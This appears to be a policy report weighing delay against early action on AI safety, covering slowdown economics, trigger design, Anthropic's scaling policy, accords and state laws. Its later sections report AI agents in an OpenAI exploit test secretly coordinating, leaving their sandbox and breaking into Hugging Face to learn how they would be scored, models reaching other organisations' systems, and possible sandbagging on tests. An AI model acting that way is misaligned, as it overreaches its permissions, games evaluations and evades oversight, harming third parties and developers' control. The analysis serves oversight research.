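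The American lead in computing power also leaves some room for safety measures. Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient in frontier AI and says democracies have a substantial lead in it. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage and estimates that concrete safety demands short of a full pause would affect the race by perhaps 1 to 2 percent. That may be too low, since OpenAI's monitoring alone adds about 20 percent to the cost of running the models it covers. But even if the United States lost a fifth of its computing power, it would still have an eightfold advantage. Competition with China is therefore a poor reason to defer monitoring or audits, though it remains a serious objection to a long pause by one country.

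### Obstacles to acting together in 2026

Companies that agree to slow down risk breaking antitrust law. On September 18, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, hoping to represent paying users nationwide. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies reached an illegal agreement largely on September 12, when Amodei published his essay and the heads of the other three publicly agreed with it. The subscribers also cite the July employee statement and argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable.

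The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). If their view of the law is right, companies may slow down alone, which competition discourages, but may not agree to slow down together, which would remove that problem. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering safety conversations. Altman replied that the work need not wait for one, the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported. The suit's claims are unproven, but even if it fails, it gives company lawyers a reason to discourage such talks.

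Washington distrusts slowdown proposals because it fears losing its lead, while Chinese commentators see them as an attempt to preserve that lead. Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of Chinese state media, quotes the telecom analyst Ma Jihua as saying, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Ma has a point, because the chip controls in Amodei's plan reduce what China could expect to gain by cooperating. In Tan's model, a smaller share for the runner-up strengthens the incentive to race.

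Nothing Trump and Xi have announced so far limits the pace of AI development. When they met in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump also announced "joint guardrails", a change from his earlier stance, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American companies still needed to keep their lead, and three days before the meeting the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

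Checking such a limit would also be difficult. Within one country, auditors with access to a company's systems could see how it used its computing power. The AI Futures Project expects that inspectors checking another country would need hardware such as taps on data-centre networks, and a way to find computing power that a government has hidden. Without these in place, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips to reassure the other, and so give up far more than the slowdown itself would require.

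### How the decision depends on who makes it

A lone developer should not defer safeguards that mainly protect it from its own mistakes or from theft, because those are worth having whatever its rivals do. It can also bear a short halt to repair a known fault, as OpenAI did. A long pause is much harder to justify, because America's lead over China does not help a company whose closest rival is also American, and most of the danger would continue even if that company stopped. A long pause makes sense if the developer's own model is unusually dangerous, or if stopping would persuade others to stop. A developer that decides to race because it trusts itself more than its rivals should ask outsiders to check that belief. Offering to slow down if others do would do little commercial harm, but the September lawsuit cites public support for a joint slowdown as evidence of an illegal agreement.

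If several companies slow down together, they no longer lose ground to one another, but rivals outside the group can still gain on them. Meta's head opposed Amodei's plan, and the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were only 4.4 months behind in September. The group could probably manage a moderate slowdown of a few months. Its safest legal course is to ask the government to impose the same limit on every company.

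A single government can limit the pace of AI development without relying on a private agreement, and it can also require deposits or safety certificates. The United States could delay for roughly four months to a year, depending on how much China relies on copying. The AI Futures Project points out that the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. But a government that uses up its lead early may have to speed up just when the models are most dangerous, so it should improve security first. A government unwilling to limit the pace can still make the country more resilient and keep its options open, which *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends however fast AI develops.

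Several governments acting together could gain years, possibly decades, according to the AI Futures Project. They could then choose the length of a delay by weighing its benefits against its risks, without being limited by the size of anyone's lead. But chips left unused during a long agreement would worsen the overhang if the agreement collapsed, so the governments would need to agree in advance on what happens to those chips if one of them withdraws.

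## Preparing now and acting on a trigger

Most ways of slowing AI down depend on inspectors, monitoring equipment and legal powers that do not exist yet. Putting these in place costs far less than a slowdown, so a decision-maker can fund them now and slow development only if a trigger is met. People who disagree about almost everything else in this debate tend to accept this approach, at least in principle. It fails if the preparation does not make a slowdown possible in time, or if nobody acts when the trigger is met.

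### What preparation is worth

The earlier worked example had a measure that costs 10, a harm of 200 that is real with probability 0.1, and a 10 percent chance that a real harm strikes within the year. Waiting looked cheap because the decision-maker was certain to notice a real danger and could buy protection at once. Suppose the chance of noticing it is only 50 percent. Waiting then costs

0.1 × [20 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 200)] = 11.45,

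which is more than the 10 it costs to act now. But suppose that spending 1 on preparation, such as better tests and compulsory incident reports, raises the chance to 90 percent. The total becomes

1 + 0.1 × [20 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 200)] = 5.61.

Preparing and waiting is now much cheaper than acting at once, and would stay cheaper until the preparation itself cost 5.39. False alarms do not easily change this. Even if one harmless case in five triggered the measure, the total cost would be 7.41.

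Harm during the year accounts for 2 of the 5.61, and this kind of preparation does not prevent it. If a real danger had more than about a 36 percent chance of striking within the year, acting now would give a lower total even for someone well prepared.

The tests must also detect the danger early enough for a response. Suppose they catch 90 percent of real dangers, but the measure takes so long to build that it would be ready in only half of those cases. The chance of a successful response falls to 45 percent, and preparing and waiting costs 13.3. A government in that position would have done better to act immediately, even though its tests work well. If the measure is instead always ready but the people in charge sometimes ignore the warning, they have to heed it more than about 71 percent of the time for preparing and waiting to be better than acting now.

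### What the proposals would build

Winter and Bullock make the general case for governments to prepare in *Radical Optionality*. They assume that AI may transform society within about ten years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, that nobody knows how it will develop or how best to govern it, and that it will eventually need some governing. Their argument depends most on a fifth assumption, that competent institutions take a long time to build. If a regulator could hire experts and write good rules in a month, it would lose little by starting late.

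They want governments to hold off on restrictive rules and spend on capacity instead. Developers would report on their most advanced models, and employees would have protected channels for warning officials. Governments would build their ability to test models before release, share information with close allies, and publish voluntary security standards. Agencies could update legal definitions without a new statute. Bullock (2026) adds that governments must be able to hire and keep talented people, and notes that Britain's AI Security Institute has ten times the funding of its American counterpart.

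Winter and Bullock say that the burden on companies would be negligible and that taxpayers would bear the cost. That is fair for whistleblower protection, but compulsory testing can burden a company by delaying a release. They also don't say when a government should use its new capacity, as a reader of Bullock's essay pointed out.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in his own name, calls this kind of preparation "building the brakes". Some opponents of restraint admit that in some realistic cases humanity might survive only by holding AI back, and Carlsmith replies that their plan for those cases amounts to dying. He also argues, as Abraham and colleagues do, that rivals may hold back if each expects the other to, so it helps if each can credibly show that it is willing and able to stop.

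In the July 2026 statement, employees asked for tools of this kind but did not describe them. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they wanted the option to pause, with a third party to support the pause when the time came.

To specify the tools, IFP has since proposed an "if-then" form of pacing. The government would identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving customers, building new applications, making AI research safer or strengthening society's defences.

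Carrying out its 23 recommendations would provide much of what such a system needs. Congress would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, at least $84 million a year. The Center and the industry would jointly develop ways to verify what a data centre is doing. This work would start with test hardware and prize competitions and lead to one fully verifiable data centre. Intelligence agencies would learn to monitor other countries' computing without their help. Other recommendations cover defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, and talks with China on shared guidelines.

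IFP's criteria for choosing these measures are also useful for judging measures it doesn't list. A preparatory measure should target only serious and irreversible harms, barely slow the spread of existing AI, and either cost little or bring benefits even if the fears prove wrong. It should not put careful companies or countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse. Better defences against disease easily meet these criteria. Tighter chip controls, which IFP also recommends, are harder to count as preparation because they impose costs now and may make China less willing to cooperate later.

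In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for legal powers as well as capacity. His outline for a law has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* that companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model, and a regulator could block its release or its training.

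The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports these ideas but doubts they would constrain companies. He expects a company could game its risk reports, and notes that Anthropic already keeps a separate framework for California's transparency law alongside its own policy. He also thinks the companies have not given embedded evaluators quite the employee-like access they promised, because they want to protect trade secrets.

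### Setting the trigger

A safety measure prepared in advance needs a rule for when to use it. The table lists five questions the rule should answer, with invented answers for a model that might be able to break into well-defended computer networks.

| Question | Answer that invites argument | More usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| What does someone measure? | Dangerous hacking ability | Whether the model can take over a sealed copy of a company's network without human help |
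| Who measures it? | The developer | An outside evaluator whom the developer cannot dismiss before the result is public |
| What level counts? | A serious risk | Three successes in 20 attempts |
| What follows? | Appropriate safeguards | Within seven days, the developer stops training stronger models until the evaluator confirms that its containment works |
| Who can waive it? | The chief executive | The board's safety committee, for 30 days at most and with published reasons |

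A precise rule can also help people with different expectations agree. IFP points out that some of the disagreement about pacing comes from different predictions about how far AI research can be automated. Someone who thinks AI will never double the speed of research loses little by accepting a limit that takes effect only if that happens.

That condition is hard to measure, though. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the threshold for automated research at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers could take this to mean faster growth in AI capabilities or more productive researchers, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant capabilities. Judging whether a new model meets the threshold still requires either a forecast or months of observation. Anthropic suggests it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds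 that are easier to measure.

The choice of evaluator matters because a developer that tests its own models has a reason not to find anything dangerous. A reasonable starting point is Anthropic's description of a good outside reviewer as someone who knows how tests can mislead, has no financial interest in the company, and doesn't depend entirely on AI developers for income and reputation. However, Anthropic's policy requires a review by such a person only if the model is very capable and the company has removed important information from its public risk report.

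Once the trigger is met, requiring the developer to meet a standard is better than imposing a fixed wait. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, models two companies whose AI gets better and safer with time, but which gain market share by releasing first. Both release too early, and a well-chosen minimum standard corrects this. Qi also concludes that a compulsory wait between announcing a model and releasing it backfires, because companies announce sooner and are then committed to releasing a worse model.

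That last step appears to be a mistake. In Qi's equations, the wait multiplies both companies' profits by the same factor, which cancels out, so they should announce exactly when they would otherwise have released. The wait then makes the model no worse, but also no safer, since Qi assumes that nobody can improve it during the review. Anthropic's new 14-day wait before using a model for AI research raises a similar doubt, because the terms Häggström quotes set no condition for the model to meet when the wait ends.

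### The lead-time sum

A trigger has to go off early enough for the measure to be working when the danger arrives. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If a measure takes 15 months to put in place, the trigger has to sit

14 × 15/12 = 17.5

points below the level at which models become dangerous. If progress doubles to 28 points a year, the distance is 35 points. A developer that chose 17.5 and then saw progress double would reach the danger level after seven and a half months, with the measure half built, and would spend another seven and a half months unprotected.

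The lead time should include the time it takes to notice and decide. If evaluators test models only every six months, a model may pass the trigger almost six months before anyone knows. If the company and the evaluator then argue for three months, the lead time grows from 15 months to 24, and the distance grows to 28 points, or 56 if the rate of progress doubles. Scores also jump with each new model, so the distance should include the largest jump anyone expects.

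At the recent rate of progress, 28 points takes two years. If the danger is less than two years away, the trigger should already have gone off, and a developer still waiting to act is late.

Preparing so that SL5 security can be switched on within six months, as the draft standard intends, shortens the distance a company needs to only 7 points at the recent rate. It can then wait for much better evidence before it accepts the most disruptive restrictions. This suggests using two triggers, an early one that starts the slow construction and a later one that requires the disruptive step. Anthropic adopted something similar in 2024 for models that can copy themselves and operate independently. Reaching this "checkpoint" would prompt more tests and faster work on safeguards, but would not automatically require the stricter safeguards.

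The danger level is the weakest part of the calculation. Nobody knows what score on a general index would mean that a model could take over a network, and hacking ability may rise faster than the index. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer, measured by the scale of training, between its models and the next threshold. The company dropped the figure a year later because testing methods were too immature to support it. A rough margin is still better than none, and the uncertainty is a reason to make it larger.

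### How Anthropic's triggers changed

Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, described written triggers for AI as if-then commitments. If a model has a certain capability, the company must have certain protections in place, and it will delay the model if the protections need more time. In the same piece, quoted in a comment under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he warned that such commitments might be too hard to enforce on everyone, leaving responsible companies to follow them alone.

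Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. It sorted protections into AI Safety Levels, defined the nearest two in detail and left the later ones for when it knew more. The policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind, in the wording that PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. The company then revised its own policy repeatedly:

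| Date | Main changes to the triggers |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Replaced preset tests with a written case that a model is far enough from each threshold; lengthened the testing interval from three months to six |
| March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one |
| May 2025 | Excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from the Level 3 security standard |
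| February 2026 | Dropped the commitment to pause; made the strictest protections recommendations for the whole industry |
| April 2026 | Stated that the company remains free to pause; let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside reviews |
| May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) credits the original system with leading the company to build jailbreak classifiers, which it needed to meet Level 3. Anthropic activated those safeguards in May 2025, at what it calls a reasonable cost. So the trigger worked for a measure that one company could build and afford by itself.

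Anthropic gives several reasons for abandoning the pause commitment. Some capabilities had fallen into a "zone of ambiguity", where tests could show neither that a model was safe nor that it was dangerous. The US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth. The strictest protections might be impossible without help from other companies and governments, and RAND considered SL5 security "currently not possible". Anthropic also argues that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace of development and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

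The last argument, about rivals, is the most important, and the same problem limits any long pause by one company. But Anthropic already knew about rivals in 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) explains that the first policy contained an escape clause for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the clause to cover any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. If Anthropic had displayed that clause prominently, its promise would have been weaker but much more accurate.

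Many people took the promise to be firm. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of Anthropic, who says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Karnofsky concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it would pause unilaterally. Zvi considers the change a broken promise that will make later agreements harder to trust, though he prefers an open retreat to a quiet one. Williams and Freund viewed the change negatively at first but came to see it more favourably, partly because the old system gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold.

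The new policy relies mainly on public reporting. Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as binding. Some triggers for delay remain. If Anthropic has a very capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or loses its lead. It will also delay to match its competitors' protections if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model has good ones. Both triggers depend on information about other companies, which Anthropic admits it will often lack.

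The roadmap has produced some results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks in October, almost three months early. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company has also promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by that date.

In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, even though it had given up its commitment to pause nine months earlier. It also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced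 models.

This counts against the view that a company will restrain itself only if a written rule forces it to. However, outsiders have nothing to check when a decision rests on judgment. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he names no finding that would change his mind.

### The White House accord

The White House accord of September 2026 sets deadlines for preparation but no trigger for acting. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor also checks it, and an independent board committee oversees the whole process. The signatories had recent reasons for concern, as Anthropic alone had disclosed four cases in which its models reached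 the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission.

On December 3 the White House and the companies agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor, and announce how it will introduce controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" for their board committees to review compliance by then.

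Hiring an auditor about three months after signing the accord is quick, and it removes one of the longer delays from any later measure. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so six auditors could reach incompatible verdicts. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which may help.

The larger gap is that nobody has to stop training after a bad report, although the board committee must see that the company fixes the problem. The accord also creates no legal duty; Trump called it morally binding. A company could fill the gap itself, for example by promising to suspend the affected work if its auditor finds that a control has failed and the company doesn't repair it within 30 days.

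### Missing and disputed signals

A trigger is no use if its signal never comes. A model might detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability, or a danger might come from a capability that nobody thought to measure. Perhaps more often, the signal will come but people will disagree about it. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't confidently claim that the risk is low, but the results don't show that it is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

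One remedy is for the developer to treat a threshold as crossed unless it can show that the model is well short of it. Anthropic did this when it adopted its Level 3 safeguards as a precaution. This rule causes more false alarms, but in the worked example, preparing and waiting is still better than acting now until almost half of all harmless cases trigger the measure.

Precaution is much harder to sustain when the measure is expensive. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the old threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but said a crossing was getting harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to show in detail how it had dealt with the danger of a model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, just as they were becoming relevant, the company's new policy removed both the threshold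 and the requirement. Anthropic did not ignore the risk, since by then it had published a report on the danger of sabotage by the model.

A time limit helps resolve disputes. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for urgent alerts could be adapted to slower decisions, so that the safety measure begins if evaluators cannot agree within 30 days that a model is below the threshold.

### Making triggers hard to rewrite

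Anthropic's chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy can propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company has to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so Anthropic could remove a trigger on the day that trigger would have required action.

Companies should be allowed to change their triggers, since some revisions reflect better evidence. In 2024, for example, Anthropic concluded that the level of independent operation it had first chosen did not require Level 3 safeguards. Companies should be able to tighten a trigger immediately but loosen it only after several months' notice, and not while a model is under review. This would give outsiders time to object and prevent companies from escaping a particular result by changing the test.

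Companies should also state any exception for rivals in the main text and say who decides whether it applies. Qi finds that voluntary commitments can hold between competitors if each can observe the other's promise and detect a breach. The accord's auditors could eventually supply some of that information. If a measure is too costly for one company to adopt alone, the trigger probably belongs in a law that covers all of them, because a company's board can't repeal a law when the company is under pressure.

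### Preparation in place of action

Preparation appeals to people who never intend to act, because it looks responsible and disrupts little. A government can fund verification research for years, and a company can keep publishing risk reports, while the models become more dangerous.

In the worked example, suppose a decision-maker spends 1 on preparation every year, learns nothing decisive and keeps waiting. Each year of waiting also adds up to 2 in expected harm. During the fourth year, the total can pass the 10 that acting at the start would have cost, and the decision-maker still has no protection.

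Preparation should therefore have a deadline and a result that someone can check. It should shorten the lead time, make the danger easier to detect or make the measure cheaper. If a year of work has done none of these, the decision-maker has spent money and is no better prepared than if they had waited. A drill is a good way to test preparation. For example, a company that says it could halt training within a day can halt it for an hour and see what goes wrong.

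### Powers open to misuse

Bullock admits that some readers will expect the government to use the powers in his plan where they aren't needed, and he can't promise that no official will ever abuse them. One reader replied that the Supreme Court had just ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, and that this would make it harder to build the expert, steady institution Bullock has in mind. Carlsmith worries most that international restraint may put control over AI into very few hands or give an advantage to authoritarian governments. He still supports building the capacity to restrain AI development, but accepts that in some situations the available ways of using it would do more harm than good.

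These dangers are real, but a government without carefully designed powers may use crude ones. In mid-2026 the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two of its models for several weeks, and forced OpenAI to delay the full release of one of its models. Nolan reports that the administration did this with few rules and little transparency. IFP also fears that a frightened public would demand a measure as blunt as a ban on new data centres.

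A well-written trigger can limit a government as well as a company. A law could allow officials to halt training only after independent evaluators report a specified result. It could also require officials to publish their reasons, and end the halt after 90 days unless a court or legislature extends it. Powers to collect information need their own limits, because they apply all the time and give officials access to valuable secrets. Such limits are easier to agree on before a crisis, while nobody knows which company or president they will constrain.

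## Judging past decisions to defer or to act early

A written trigger is also useful afterwards, because outsiders can compare what a decision-maker promised with what it did. Few past decisions left such a clear record, and people tend to judge them by how things turned out, even when that depended more on luck than on how careful the decision-maker was. Psychologists call this outcome bias.

### Four questions for a deferral

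A fairer judgment of the decision uses only what the decision-maker knew at the time or could easily have found out. Four questions cover most of what matters:

1. Did the decision-maker state a reason for waiting? A useful reason is one that events could contradict, such as "the technical standards will be ready by next spring".
2. Did the expected evidence arrive, and did it change anything?
3. Was the measure ready when somebody wanted it?
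4. What did the wait cost and save, and for whom? The cost includes the risk that people ran during the wait, even if nothing happened to them.

Only the reason was fully settled when the decision was made. The other answers depend largely on how people used the time that followed, so a sensible deferral can still fail because nobody did the work it was meant to allow.

### Lucky delays and invisible successes

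A good outcome is weak evidence that a decision was right, as the earlier worked example shows. With a harm of 2,000, waiting has an expected cost of 20.9 and acting now costs 10, so the decision-maker should act now. Yet the danger has only a 10 percent chance of being real, and a real danger has only a 10 percent chance of striking within the year, so the harm strikes in one case in 100. Of every 100 people who make the mistake of waiting, about 99 will get through the year unharmed, and many of them will conclude that they were right.

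If people act early and their measure works, nothing bad happens whether or not the danger was real, so the money looks wasted.

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they would have confused 2000 with 1900. Companies and governments spent years finding and fixing them. The US Commerce Department estimated the cost at about $100 billion for the United States alone. Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000, and many people decided that experts had invented the danger.

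Countries such as Italy and Russia started preparing late for the Year 2000 date change and spent much less than the United States, and they also had few failures. This gave critics better evidence than the quiet New Year that some of the American spending was unnecessary. But those countries relied less on old custom-built software, and suppliers sent them repaired programs that other customers had paid for. The fault itself was real. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women after the date changed, and more than 150 of them received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

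The best evidence for a preventive measure is a record of the faults people found while carrying it out. If a bank sets its clocks forward in a test and its payment system fails, the bank learns the value of the repair before the real date arrives. OpenAI has similar evidence for cutting its models off from the internet. After the July breach, it kept a few connections open for purposes such as logging. Business Standard reported that when OpenAI's own agents later attacked those services, in almost every one they found flaws that gave them limited internet access. These findings show that closing those routes was useful, without waiting for another breach.

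### Laws postponed to spare business

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, which include analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications, according to Euronews (2025). The duties for stand-alone systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, summarised in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), delayed the duties by 16 months for stand-alone systems and by a year for AI built into products. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for products, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies.

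The EU postponed duties under the AI Act because the technical standards and official guidance that companies were supposed to have first were not ready, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains. This reason could be checked against events. The standards would translate general legal requirements into working procedures, so a company that complied without them might have had to redo the work. The EU also wanted to reduce the burden of regulation more broadly. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, notes that the Act keeps its basic approach, so the change postpones the duties rather than quietly repealing them.

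The EU did worse at using the time it already had. In 2023, the European Commission asked standards bodies to finish their work by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. When the Commission first proposed the postponement, it planned for the duties to start six months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, or in December 2027 at the latest. The final law has only the fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but give companies the full delay even if the standards arrive early.

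The decision also came very late. The amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), six days before the old deadline. Careful companies had to prepare for duties that were then postponed by more than a year, while companies that had bet on a delay saved money. This gives companies a reason to put off preparing for the next deadline.

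Colorado postponed its AI Act and then replaced it. Governor Jared Polis signed the Act in May 2024 despite "reservations", according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, an advocacy group. The Act was due to start in February 2026, but legislators moved the date to June 30 (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). On May 14, 2026, Polis signed a replacement that starts on January 1, 2027, so the original Act will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law still covers AI used in important decisions about people, but it drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026).

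Opponents had warned that the first law would impose heavy costs and drive technology companies out of the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. They may have been right, but no company ever had to comply during the delays, so when legislators replaced the Act they had no more direct evidence of its costs than in 2024. They did use the time to negotiate a law that more of the parties could accept.

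Enforcement could be delayed again. LawFuel reported that by mid-2026 a court had suspended it until 14 days after a ruling on a challenge by xAI, and that xAI did not have to file its motion until the state had finished writing its rules. The law could therefore take effect on schedule but go unenforced for months.

The harm from both postponements falls on people who were unfairly refused a job or a loan. Older laws against discrimination still protect them, but some of the postponed duties would have made companies document how their systems work. Without those records, it is harder to tell whether anyone suffered, and therefore harder to judge the decisions to defer.

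### California's veto and its second attempt

California's SB 1047 was a bill meant to prevent AI catastrophes. Before training one of the most expensive models, a developer would have needed a written safety plan, protection against theft and the ability to shut the model down fully. The bill would also have barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required yearly outside audits from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

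When California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, so it might miss smaller dangerous ones, and that it was not based on enough evidence about where AI was heading. He asked a group of experts for that evidence, and they reported in June 2025. A year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

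SB 53 kept SB 1047's published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections, but it usually gives developers 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours. It dropped the shutdown requirement, the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the compulsory audits, which an earlier draft of the bill had deferred until 2030. The state also deferred some of its own work until January 2027, including its first recommendations on updating the law's definitions and a plan for a public computing cluster.

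California managed its deferral better than Colorado did. Newsom named what he was waiting for, it arrived within nine months, and the state passed a law soon afterwards. But the evidence does not explain everything legislators left out. They dropped the audits even though the expert group had seen value in outside assessment.

The July 2026 breach makes SB 1047's shutdown requirement look important. OpenAI received its decisive alert on July 19 and reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work with the family of research models involved. It then found another version still running, which it stopped on July 29. SB 1047 would have required OpenAI, before training began, to have a way to shut the models down promptly. Newsom could not have known about the breach when he vetoed the bill in 2024, so it should not count against his decision. But a legislator considering the same requirement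 today should take it into account.

SB 53 also has a gap that its drafters could have foreseen. A loss of control over a model counts as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone, although a separate provision covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. An agent that breaks into another company's servers might fall under neither provision. Publishing a plan also cannot make a company's leaders aware of a warning they have missed. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published the framework that explains how it complies with the California law (OpenAI, 2026). At about the same time, one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission.

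### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The breach grew out of ExploitGym, a test of whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. On July 7, OpenAI began running it with tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research.

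METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI would score them, although early reports described the attack as a theft of the test's answers. The agents could already work out the answers, but they expected a checker to reject any answer they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI was not using such a checker, so the attack gained them nothing.

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and getting online. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a shared service to communicate and to move through the network. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 4, the agents' activity took the service down. Staff found that someone had gained administrator access, rebuilt the service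 and resumed testing on July 7. The leaders of the response still did not know about the message board that their colleagues had traced ten days earlier. Agents had set up a new one by July 8, and they broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13.

Before late May, OpenAI had defensible reasons for leaving these tests with fewer safeguards. It wanted to measure what its models could do at full strength, and a filter that blocks hacking would spoil the measurement. It had also concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. But the first reason doesn't apply to monitoring, because a test can be monitored without changing it. Neither reason justified continuing after June 27. By then, the evidence that would have justified more caution had arrived, and somebody had understood much of it. Stopping the run for a few days would have delayed some test results.

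The missing safeguards differed greatly in cost:

| Safeguard | Before the breach | Likely cost of having it earlier | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for passing on warnings | Too weak | Mostly staff time | Clearer rules on who must respond, stop a run or approve a restart |
| Monitoring of models' reasoning | In use elsewhere, but not on these tests | Roughly 20 percent more computing for the tests | Compulsory for tests and reinforcement learning in which stronger models use tools |
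| Instructions and software that keep agents within bounds | In use for customers | Little money, though the test might measure less | More training to stop safely when a task is broken |
| Isolation from the internet | Incomplete | Major engineering work and delays to research | Stronger sandboxes, then no live internet access in frontier training |

The measure in the third row would have taken little effort and might have mattered a great deal. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, in later experiments, the instructions and software OpenAI uses for ChatGPT could cut the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Better preparation of the test might also have helped. Of the 898 tasks, OpenAI's models had never solved 198, some of which were probably impossible, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message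 board came from those 198. Removing every unsolved task would have made the test less able to reveal new skills, but OpenAI could have given agents an acceptable way to give up.

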